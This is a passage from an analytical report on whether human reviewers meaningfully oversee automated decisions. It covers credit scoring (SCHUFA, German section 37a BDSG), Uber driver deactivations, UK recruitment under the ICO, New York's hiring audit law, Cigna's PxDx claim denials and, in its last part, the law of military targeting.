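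On this basis, more than seven years after OQ's application, the Wiesbaden court required SCHUFA to say which of her data it used, rank them by influence on the score, and explain how changes in them would have altered the result. SCHUFA also had to explain why 85.96 percent counted as a high risk for someone with her record, but it could keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The court didn't give OQ the loan or order a new decision, and it let the authority choose how to enforce the ruling.

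An explanation like this could also make a human reviewer more useful. If an employee knows that OQ's score fell mostly because of one factor, they can ask whether that factor means what it usually does in OQ's case. Without the explanation, a reviewer can do little except trust the score or ignore it.

### Two cases without a human

Two decisions of September 2025 are sometimes cited alongside SCHUFA, but no human took part in the refusals. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes both. In Austria, a consumer applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it within about a minute because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. In August 2024, the privacy group noyb complained on the consumer's behalf to the Austrian data protection authority. The authority reconstructed the process and found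 that nobody had taken part in the rejection (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

The authority applied the CJEU's reasoning separately to the agency, KSV1870, and the supplier. It allowed the supplier's automatic rejection because it accepted that this was necessary for entering into a contract with the consumer. KSV1870's score was unlawful because the agency had no contract with the consumer and no other exception applied. The authority banned KSV1870 from using the consumer's data to calculate scores for automated decisions without consent. It also found that both companies had failed to give the consumer enough information, but it did not require the supplier to employ a reviewer.

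Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros on 30 September 2025 for failing to explain automated decisions to customers. The company's software had rejected credit card applications without human intervention. When customers asked why, the company sent them standard phrases instead of intelligible information about the logic behind the decisions.

Neither case tests whether an employee's click is enough, because neither company could show that an employee had clicked. But the cases do show what a lender might hope to gain by adding an employee. If an employee at the Hamburg company had confirmed each rejection, the company could have argued that it owed no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. Under the regulators' guidelines, that argument should fail if the employee only confirmed rejections, but the authority would first have had to investigate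 how the employee worked.

### What SCHUFA and the lenders changed

The clearest change has been to the score. In April 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score that consumers can calculate themselves from twelve published criteria, each worth a stated number of points. These replace more than 250 possible factors. SCHUFA has been introducing the new score in stages since spring 2026. PwC Legal connects the reform with the two CJEU rulings and says lenders must also tell consumers how scores affect their decisions. The Wiesbaden court used the announcement against SCHUFA, asking why it still needed to keep the old score secret if it was about to publish the new one.

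*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, deals with complaints about how transparent and understandable the new score is. Even a perfectly clear score would address only the first condition for meaningful review, which is information. A bank employee who sees the twelve criteria may still lack the time to think about them or the authority to lend despite them.

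Lenders have left much less public evidence of what they changed. PayTechLaw tells them that using a score as a knock-out criterion risks bringing Article 22 into play. To avoid this, they should be able to show that the score has only a supporting role in an overall assessment, and this "may also include documented human involvement". PayTechLaw doesn't specify how much the person must do, so a lender could follow the advice by giving its staff real discretion, or by adding a signature and a text box. Nobody has published figures on how many lenders added reviewers or how often those reviewers disagree with a score.

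Court cases have revealed little about how bank employees use scores, because at the time of PayTechLaw's review, claimants had sued only SCHUFA. Banks were usually just sources of evidence, so judges had little occasion to examine their employees' work. PayTechLaw warns banks that they are responsible for their own use of a score. An unlawfully calculated score does not automatically make a bank's decision unlawful, but a bank is in a worse position if it knows the score was calculated unlawfully.

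### Germany's new scoring law

Germany now allows automated scoring under certain conditions. The Bundestag passed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act in April 2026, as part of a law on consumer credit, and it took effect on 20 November. In committee, the governing parties voted for the law, and the AfD, the Greens and the Left voted against it, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026).

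Under the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision no longer applies to scores that companies use to decide about contracts. In return, the law prohibits companies from scoring minors or using a person's age, sex, name or address, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or especially sensitive data such as health records to make the scores. On request, whoever produces the score must disclose the data and criteria used, how it weights the most influential ones, what the score means, and who received it.

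The law also gives applicants the right to contest a decision based on a score, state their case, and have a human decide. A bank no longer needs an employee to click on every refusal to make automated scoring lawful, but it must provide one for applicants who object to a refusal.

A review after a complaint has some advantages over a routine sign-off, because fewer cases reach the reviewer, so each can get more time, and the applicant can bring facts that the software never had. If OQ applied today, she could learn which criteria had lowered her score and show an employee that she had paid off her mortgage commitments on time. But most people who don't get a loan may never complain. The section itself also doesn't require the natural person to have training, extra information or the power to depart from the bank's lending policy. An employee who looks at the same score and repeats the refusal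 would be involved only nominally, like one who had signed it in the first place.

Lenders also have a legal reason to claim that a human decides. If an employee really decides, the list of forbidden data in section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) does not apply directly. Germany's data protection authorities explained the section's scope on 26 November 2026, in Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They say that it is only an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR and applies directly only to automated decisions. It is not a legal basis for processing data, so every company still needs one under Article 6.

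This could matter to companies that want to use the forbidden data. During the legislative process, the industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that a complete ban on address and account data would endanger established fraud prevention methods and harm consumers. A lender that agrees could put an employee at the end of the process and argue that the ban no longer covers it. To limit the benefit of doing so, the authorities expect companies that rely on their legitimate interests to consider the list when weighing those interests against the applicant's, even if the score doesn't serve an automated decision. This is weaker than a ban, because a company can argue that its interests prevail in a particular case.

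For consumer loans, the EU directive that Germany was implementing instead gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever the creditworthiness check "involves" automated processing. A lender cannot avoid this duty by adding an employee, since the check still involves the software. iff (2026), a financial research institute in Hamburg, notes that the directive's new rules on these checks focus more on automated processes.

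### The proposed change to Article 22, and the American alternative

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. Its text turns the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of the conditions under which companies may make them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would help a lender in roughly the same way as the contract exception helped the Austrian energy supplier, and would give the lender less reason to involve an employee in the decision. The change would help a credit agency less, because it has no contract with the consumer. PPC Land reported in its article on the Wiesbaden ruling that the proposal still needed legislative approval, with timelines extending years ahead.

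The proposal keeps the word "solely", so a company could still try to avoid the conditions by pointing to a human. It has less reason to do so if the conditions are easy to meet. If a lender may automate whenever it has a contract to conclude, the main burdens left are explaining the decision and reviewing it on request, which some lenders may still prefer to avoid.

US credit law gives lenders less incentive to add a person. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they can ask for them. Genicot notes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires credit agencies to disclose scores on request, with the key factors that lowered them, whatever a lender later does with the score. These duties are the same whether software or a loan officer made the decision, so a lender can't avoid giving reasons by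 having an employee approve the refusal, though the reasons it gives may still be poor.

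## Hiring and dismissal: human review of automated decisions about workers

Drivers who lost their Uber accounts sued Uber, whose own staff had reviewed the accounts, so the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide how much those reviewers had contributed to the decisions. German courts rarely had to examine a bank employee's role in refusing a loan, because claimants sued the credit agency.

### Two employees in Kraków

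On 4 April 2023 the court ruled in three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, three drivers in Britain and one in Portugal challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts. Uber had accused all four of fraud and told them the decision was final.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, describes Uber's defence under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. Uber said that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. It said internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond what the software supplied before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the team worked in Kraków and that, according to Uber, it investigated every case by hand.

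In 2021, Uber told a lower court that specialists had investigated thoroughly and that two employees had then made a unanimous decision. The judges accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq. The appeal judges wanted evidence of what the employees had done in these drivers' cases. For three of the four drivers, Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted them or heard their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent. The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), where a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer works.

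The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible enough. An interview is useful evidence because it can bring out facts the software never had, but it is not conclusive. An employee can hold one after making up their mind, and a careful analyst might clear a driver from trip records alone. The number of flagged drivers whom the Kraków team had let back onto the app would have been more informative.

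The drivers' right to an explanation depended on the same finding. The court held that people have a right to information about an algorithm's logic only when a decision is solely automated, so Uber had to explain the logic to the three drivers but not to the one it had interviewed. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person makes. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for such information although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company may avoid the duty to explain by holding a short interview.

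In the Ola case, the drivers wanted information about the company's software, including a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile. According to WageIndicator, the court ordered Ola to provide it and rejected Ola's and Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Uber was slow to comply with the order against it, and in October 2023 a court imposed a penalty of 584,000 euros for the delay, according to Eurofound, an EU agency.

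Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, sees the Uber ruling as part of a wider pattern in which companies have to prove that their human review was real. He endorses a test that requires someone to have intervened in the individual case in a way that would have changed the outcome. Read literally, this test would exclude careful reviewers who rightly agree with the software. But putting the burden of proof on the company seems fair, since only Uber could know what its employees in Kraków had looked at.

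### The block before the review

A human review of the final decision may also come too late. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over account blocks between 2018 and 2022. The case began when CNIL, the French regulator, received complaints from 171 drivers in France. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber blocked drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and when it blocked them temporarily or permanently for low ratings.

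Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that temporary ones were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has given a final judgment.

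If the fine stands, a company can't satisfy the rule by putting reviewers only at the end of the process. If the software flags a driver for suspected needless detours, the driver loses income at once, even if an employee later restores the account. In a collective claim published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, the group WIE International argues that Uber also breaks the rule each time its software sets the pay for a ride and chooses the driver.

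### Britain puts the test into law

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A British employer therefore can't argue that any human step stops a decision from being solely automated, even if a literal reading of "solely" would allow it.

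The Act also made solely automated decisions easier to justify. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, described the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy. A law firm's note on Chambers explains that recruiters used to need the candidate's consent or a contractual necessity, but can now rely on their own legitimate interests unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell candidates about the automated decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide a human review on request.

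An employer doesn't need to offer these safeguards if humans are meaningfully involved in every decision, so it is convenient for employers to believe that their managers are really deciding.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

The main finding of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, is that many employers who use automated recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", without the safeguards the law requires. The report draws on interviews with "over 30" employers (37, according to Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment*), who spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation.

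National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that automation was most common in the early filtering of candidates. A typical tool analyses an application or a skills test and calculates a "fit" score, using weights the recruiter set for qualities such as adaptability. A hiring manager sees the scores on a dashboard and selects who goes through to the next stage. Most employers told the ICO that the tool only supported the manager's decision.

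*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, includes a case study in which a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone and can open every candidate's answers. In practice, the manager studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones, who have low scores, before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one.

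So the same manager can be a real decision-maker for one applicant and a nominal one for the next. The manager reads answers, compares people and sometimes disagrees with the tool, but does this for candidates the software already favours. Applicants who are turned down, whom the rule is mainly meant to protect, get almost none of this attention. An employer who watches the manager at work may still reasonably conclude that a human is in charge.

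Employers can reasonably reply that a manager with 800 paper applications and one vacancy would not read them all carefully either, and might stop after finding ten good ones. A score may be a fairer way to choose which ones to read than the order in which they arrived. The ICO accepts that these tools exist to reduce human labour and doesn't require employers to stop using them. Employers may either involve a person meaningfully in every candidate's case or admit that the rejections are automated and provide the safeguards.

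The ICO does not count an employer's advance choice of weights as a human decision, because nobody at that stage is considering a particular candidate. It allows simple filters that apply a specific rule set by a human, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. A pass mark is harder to classify. If a manager decides to reject everyone who scores below 60, a person has chosen the threshold, but the software still determines each candidate's score.

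Because the employers volunteered, the study can't be used to estimate what share of British employers make this mistake. It may understate the problem, because firms that agree to talk to a regulator may be more careful than average, or overstate it, because they may be large firms that automate more than others. The ICO didn't publish how many of the employers made the mistake, how often managers advanced low-scoring candidates, or how long managers spent on each file. The study is better evidence of how the mistake happens, since the employers described their own processes and had little reason to make them look worse. For a rough idea of scale, the ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37 percent said they automated rejections entirely.

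### The draft guidance

On the day of the report, the ICO also published draft guidance on the new articles. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a trained person with authority to change the decision must consider each case before the employer acts on the decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record what the person did.

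One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement is rather generous. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a personnel manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO doesn't mention whether the manager asked why the employee was late or had ever declined to issue a warning. A manager who approves every flag would be in much the same position as the one who rejects every red candidate.

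The ICO closed its consultation on the draft guidance on 29 May (ICO, 2026). In June, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft and said the old version would remain until the new one was final. Employers have to obey Article 22A in the meantime, but the detailed standard for reviewers could still change.

### New York's audit law

In New York City, an employer's duties also depend on the human's role in hiring, but the city measures that role by how much weight the employer gives an automated tool's score. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results, and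 notify candidates in advance.

The city's rules define the quoted phrase narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including human judgement. This is broader than the British test in one respect, since the duty can apply even if a manager thinks carefully about every candidate. But an employer that gives the score the same weight as several other factors needs no audit. The employer in the ICO's case study could probably claim sincerely to have done so, since its manager had instructions to review everyone, although the red label determined the outcome for many candidates.

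*Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, was an early test of compliance. For the study, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because a missing notice can have several causes. The employer may be breaking the law, or it may have posted the notice where the students didn't find it. It may also not use such a tool, or may use one whose score carries too little weight for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct because the employer itself judges whether the law applies, and it doesn't have to publish its reasons when it decides that it doesn't. The paper's title refers to this problem.

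They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio compares one group's selection rate with that of the most favoured group, and American regulators often treat a figure below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had an incentive to reconsider how much its managers relied on the score, conclude that the law didn't apply, and publish nothing.

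A New York State Comptroller audit of the law's enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that some of the silence was non-compliance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years, but complaints would likely be rare even if violations were common, because a candidate who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software scored them. The violations the auditors found remained potential because proving one usually requires finding out how much weight a company's managers gave the score.

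### Invented and overrated reviewers

None of this evidence proves that an employer invented a human step to get around the law. The Amsterdam judges found that Uber had failed to prove a meaningful review. The review could have been a sham, the work of a hurried team, or careful work that Uber documented poorly. The ICO describes employers who thought they had a human decision-maker but mostly did not. Whether an employer meant to evade the law affects what it is likely to do when somebody points out the problem.

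An employer can overrate a human reviewer before the reviewer has handled any cases. Mike describes a Portuguese university that planned to use software to watch students through their webcams during exams and score the likelihood of cheating. Professors would decide whether to investigate, so the university argued that no automated decision would occur. Portugal's data protection authority disagreed in 2021. The professors had the formal power to disagree with the system but no guidance on what a score meant, so the regulator thought they might end up confirming the system's results as a rule.

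An employer that sincerely believes its managers review low-scoring applications can test that belief by checking how many they opened last month and how many of those candidates they advanced. If the answer is almost none, it can give the managers more time or admit that the software is rejecting people. An employer that wants a reviewer only for legal cover already knows the review is nominal, and may respond to criticism of it by having managers type a reason beside each rejection. Some employers are harder to classify because they could easily check the figures but prefer not to. Since the ICO's report, it has been harder for a British employer in that position to call its belief an honest mistake.

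## Health insurance: doctors who sign denials in bulk

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. Unlike the hiring manager in the ICO's case study, the reviewer must therefore be medically qualified. But in March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had signed hundreds of thousands of refusals without opening the patients' files.

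### Why a doctor has to decide

When an insurer calls a test "not medically necessary", it overrules the doctor who ordered it, usually without having seen the patient, and it or its client saves money. State regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors, the doctors insurers employ to review claims, to examine patient records, consult the coverage policy and use their own expertise. Maryland requires them to be objective and flexible in each case. In California, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary. Cigna's members say their plans also stated that a medical director would decide what was necessary.

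The requirement also protects patients by making refusals expensive. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screens the claim and a medical director then reviews it. Paying for a cheap test cost less than denying it, so patients with small claims benefited from the rule even though no doctor looked at their cases.

### How PxDx works

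Cigna's system removed most of that cost. Cigna hired Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, in 2010 to find savings, and he then developed the system. He had built something similar at the insurer UnitedHealthcare. His team listed the diagnoses for which Cigna would accept certain tests and procedures. The list became known as PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

When a bill arrives after treatment, software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If the pair is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If not, a medical director receives the claim in a batch and signs the denials electronically. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require Cigna to hire many more doctors.

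In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It was then paying for every such test without review. Cigna added the test after its staff estimated that PxDx would turn down more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If an ordinary review costs a few hundred dollars, Cigna would have lost money by having doctors consider these claims properly.

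The doctor's step can be nominal even when the software is simple. Cigna (2023) says PxDx is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm, just software that matches codes. A lookup in a list is an algorithm in the ordinary technical sense, but Cigna is right that it is simple. A doctor who cannot see the patient's history has little evidence for questioning the software's answer, so automation bias isn't needed to explain the result.

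### 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In a follow-up article, ProPublica attributed the figures to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. It did not publish the calculation, so readers can't tell how Cigna measured the time or whether the average includes pauses between batches. Cigna says the average is inaccurate but has not offered another.

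The number of claims per doctor is more informative, because it limits how long a review could have taken. According to the spreadsheet, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A doctor who did nothing else for eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months would have had just under ten seconds per claim. At 1.2 seconds each, the claims would have taken about 40 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken about 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

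The average of 1.2 seconds per claim also roughly fits how former staff describe the job. One doctor said that 50 claims took "all of 10 seconds", or a fifth of a second each. In Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna says it sends a doctor no more than 50 claims at a time, for individual review. At the average rate, a full batch would take one minute.

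A doctor may be able to confirm in ten seconds that two codes don't match, but the software has already done that. The doctor could contribute only by asking whether the patient needed the test despite the mismatch, and the answer is usually in the medical record. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

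### Cigna's defence

Cigna replies that PxDx speeds up payment. It says the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening. It also says the software automatically approves 94 percent of the claims it checks, and that the denials are less than 1 percent of all Cigna's claims. Patients have already had the treatment, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for what Cigna refuses to pay. The treating doctor can also resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna says the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, though ProPublica notes that Cigna has provided no evidence of how much it passed on.

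These are reasons to think a wrong denial does less harm, and some are persuasive. A patient who never receives a bill has lost little. But the approval rate doesn't show that Cigna's doctors reviewed anything, since the legal requirement applies to refusals. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6 percent, the software checked about five million claims in those two months and sent the doctors only the ones it had marked for refusal.

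Cigna's better argument is that doctors had already exercised medical judgement when they wrote the coverage policies. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in the lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant policy and other basic information, and approved a denial if they agreed with it. That may be enough for a doctor to decide a claim for a cosmetic skin treatment.

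Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

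Cigna does not say in its defence how often its medical directors refused to sign a denial. If they regularly sent claims back for payment, the review had some effect. The spreadsheet ProPublica saw lists only how many cases each doctor handled, and former doctors said those cases were all denials. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared PxDx cases. The scorecard could discourage them from stopping to read a claim even if, as Cigna says, they have no incentive to deny claims.

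It is harder to say whether the review was a sham. A former executive who helped conceive the programme recalled that colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. A congressional committee later requested the legal memoranda, which might show what the lawyers thought the doctors would do.

### The lawsuits

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other members sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that PxDx only identified claims the company had a right to deny, and that nothing in the plaintiffs' plans ruled out such a process. It also argued that doctors made the decisions, because doctors used the system.

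Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that last argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). On Cigna's reading, an algorithm could decide as long as a doctor "pushes the button" at the end. Drozd found that this contradicts the ordinary meaning of a promise that a medical director will decide. He applied the same reasoning to the California statute, adding that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

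Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that a judge at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible. Drozd therefore accepted the plaintiffs' allegations about the 1.2 seconds and the unopened files as true. Cigna can still win by proving that its doctors did more than the plaintiffs allege.

The plaintiffs lost their claim for benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. But a member can have a right to a doctor's decision without having a right to the money. If Cigna is right that every denial was correct, it may still have broken its promise about who would decide, though the members would then have lost much less.

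Kisting-Leung herself dropped out of the main part of the case. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that Cigna had sent no such letter for her claims or those of two other plaintiffs. The three plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common obstacle, because patients struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claims when the insurer denies using one.

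In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether services are medically necessary. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to represent a whole class of members, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027. They share evidence with a similar case in Connecticut. The trial had been set for November 2027, so a finding on what the doctors did may be a long way off.

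A separate case in Minnesota concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families of members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the public insurance system for older people) allege that the company used these estimates to cut off care against the advice of treating doctors. UnitedHealth says that its staff use the program only as a guide and that it does not decide coverage. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families argue that the company had broken its contract, which promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. In January 2026 the families were still asking the court to make UnitedHealth hand over evidence. The insurance consultancy NFP cites a Senate committee report that linked claims software to a surge in the largest insurers' refusals to cover this kind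 of care.

### What appeals can and cannot show

Critics often cite appeals as evidence that insurers wrongly refuse claims. According to ProPublica, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna that members of its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and that about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded.

The 80 percent figure covers only refusals that members appealed, so it can't be taken as the share of all refusals that were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and they may send in records that the first reviewer never had. Successful appeals made up 16 percent of all refusals, and nobody re-examined the four in five that members didn't contest. The share of wrong refusals would be at most 16 percent if all the uncontested ones were correct, but it could be as high as 96 percent if all of them were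 wrong. The figures also come from a different process, since PxDx applies to cheap tests after treatment, and McMorris Rodgers asked only what would follow if they were "at all illustrative".

Cigna estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave 95 percent of the denials untested. The appeal rate across American health insurers may be far lower. PBS cites federal data in which companies issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2 percent of them.

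A low appeal rate is also poor evidence that patients accept the decisions. Someone who gets a bill for a few hundred dollars may pay it to avoid months of letters. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, was explaining the economics, not reporting a policy, when he described the insurer's reasoning as "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" To find the real error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all denials, appealed or not, with the full medical records.

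### Signature, individual review or proof

Under California's old statute, "no individual" other than a licensed professional may refuse care as unnecessary. Read literally, this restricts people but not software. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, closes that gap by forbidding an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Arguing that PxDx is too simple to be AI would therefore not help Cigna. The law also covers reviews after treatment.

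SB 1120 requires the doctor to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who sees only a pair of billing codes can hardly do that. Regulators may inspect the software, but the law does not specifically require insurers to record what the doctor read or how long the review took. A regulator would therefore have to investigate to find out whether the doctor actually reviewed the case.

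Other states have taken different approaches. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in the summer of 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. It applies whatever software the insurer uses. Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, instead bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly" and lets the state's insurance commissioner audit how companies use them. An insurer could still argue that its software only sorts claims and that the doctor who signs makes the whole decision, which is close to what Cigna argued in California.

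Since 2024, federal rules for Medicare Advantage have required insurers to base these decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history and doctors' notes, and to have a physician or another suitable professional review a refusal. Many working Americans are covered by neither these rules nor state insurance laws, which generally don't apply to employers that pay their employees' medical claims themselves. For these employees, the most useful protection may be a promise in the plan that a medical director will decide. Drozd's ruling makes it harder for an insurer to meet that promise by having a doctor just click to sign a denial.

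None of these rules requires insurers to prove routinely that each review took place. Much of the evidence would be easy to collect, since Cigna was already counting and timing each doctor's cases. An insurer could also track how often each doctor opened the medical record and how often they refused to sign. If regulators received these figures every year, they would not have to wait for a leak.

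## Military targeting: officers who approve machine-generated targets

Unlike an insurer's refusal to pay, an air strike cannot be appealed, so any human review of a target has to happen beforehand. Armed forces that use software to propose targets say people still decide what to attack. But Israeli and American insiders have told reporters of checks that took about 20 seconds and of senior officials who ignored warnings about outdated intelligence.

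### What the law of war requires

The main written rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm. They must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most lawyers regard these duties as customary law, which binds every state.

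"Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The law therefore sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't list what a reviewer must read. A pilot under fire may have to decide in seconds, while staff planning a war can spend months on one building. The duty also covers the whole process, not just the final approval. A commander may lawfully approve a target after a glance if analysts and lawyers have recently examined it properly, but could break the law by doing so if nobody else had examined it.

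A mistake in verification also affects the later steps. An officer who believes that a building houses naval staff will expect few civilian deaths, so even a lawyer who carefully weighs that harm against the military advantage will favour the attack. The protocol requires planners who are in doubt to presume that a school is civilian, but this helps only if they know that the building might be a school.

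### Directive 3000.09

The best-known American policy on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the rewrite kept this wording and that American diplomats have made it central to their position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up the ambiguity.

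"Appropriate" sets no minimum time or depth of review either. There is a case for this flexibility, since a ship's crew shooting down an incoming missile can't deliberate like staff planning a raid. But the rule covers what a weapon must allow, so a system that gives an officer an hour to think complies even if the officer takes ten seconds. The directive separately requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, according to the Department of Defense summary, and the law of war again requires what is feasible.

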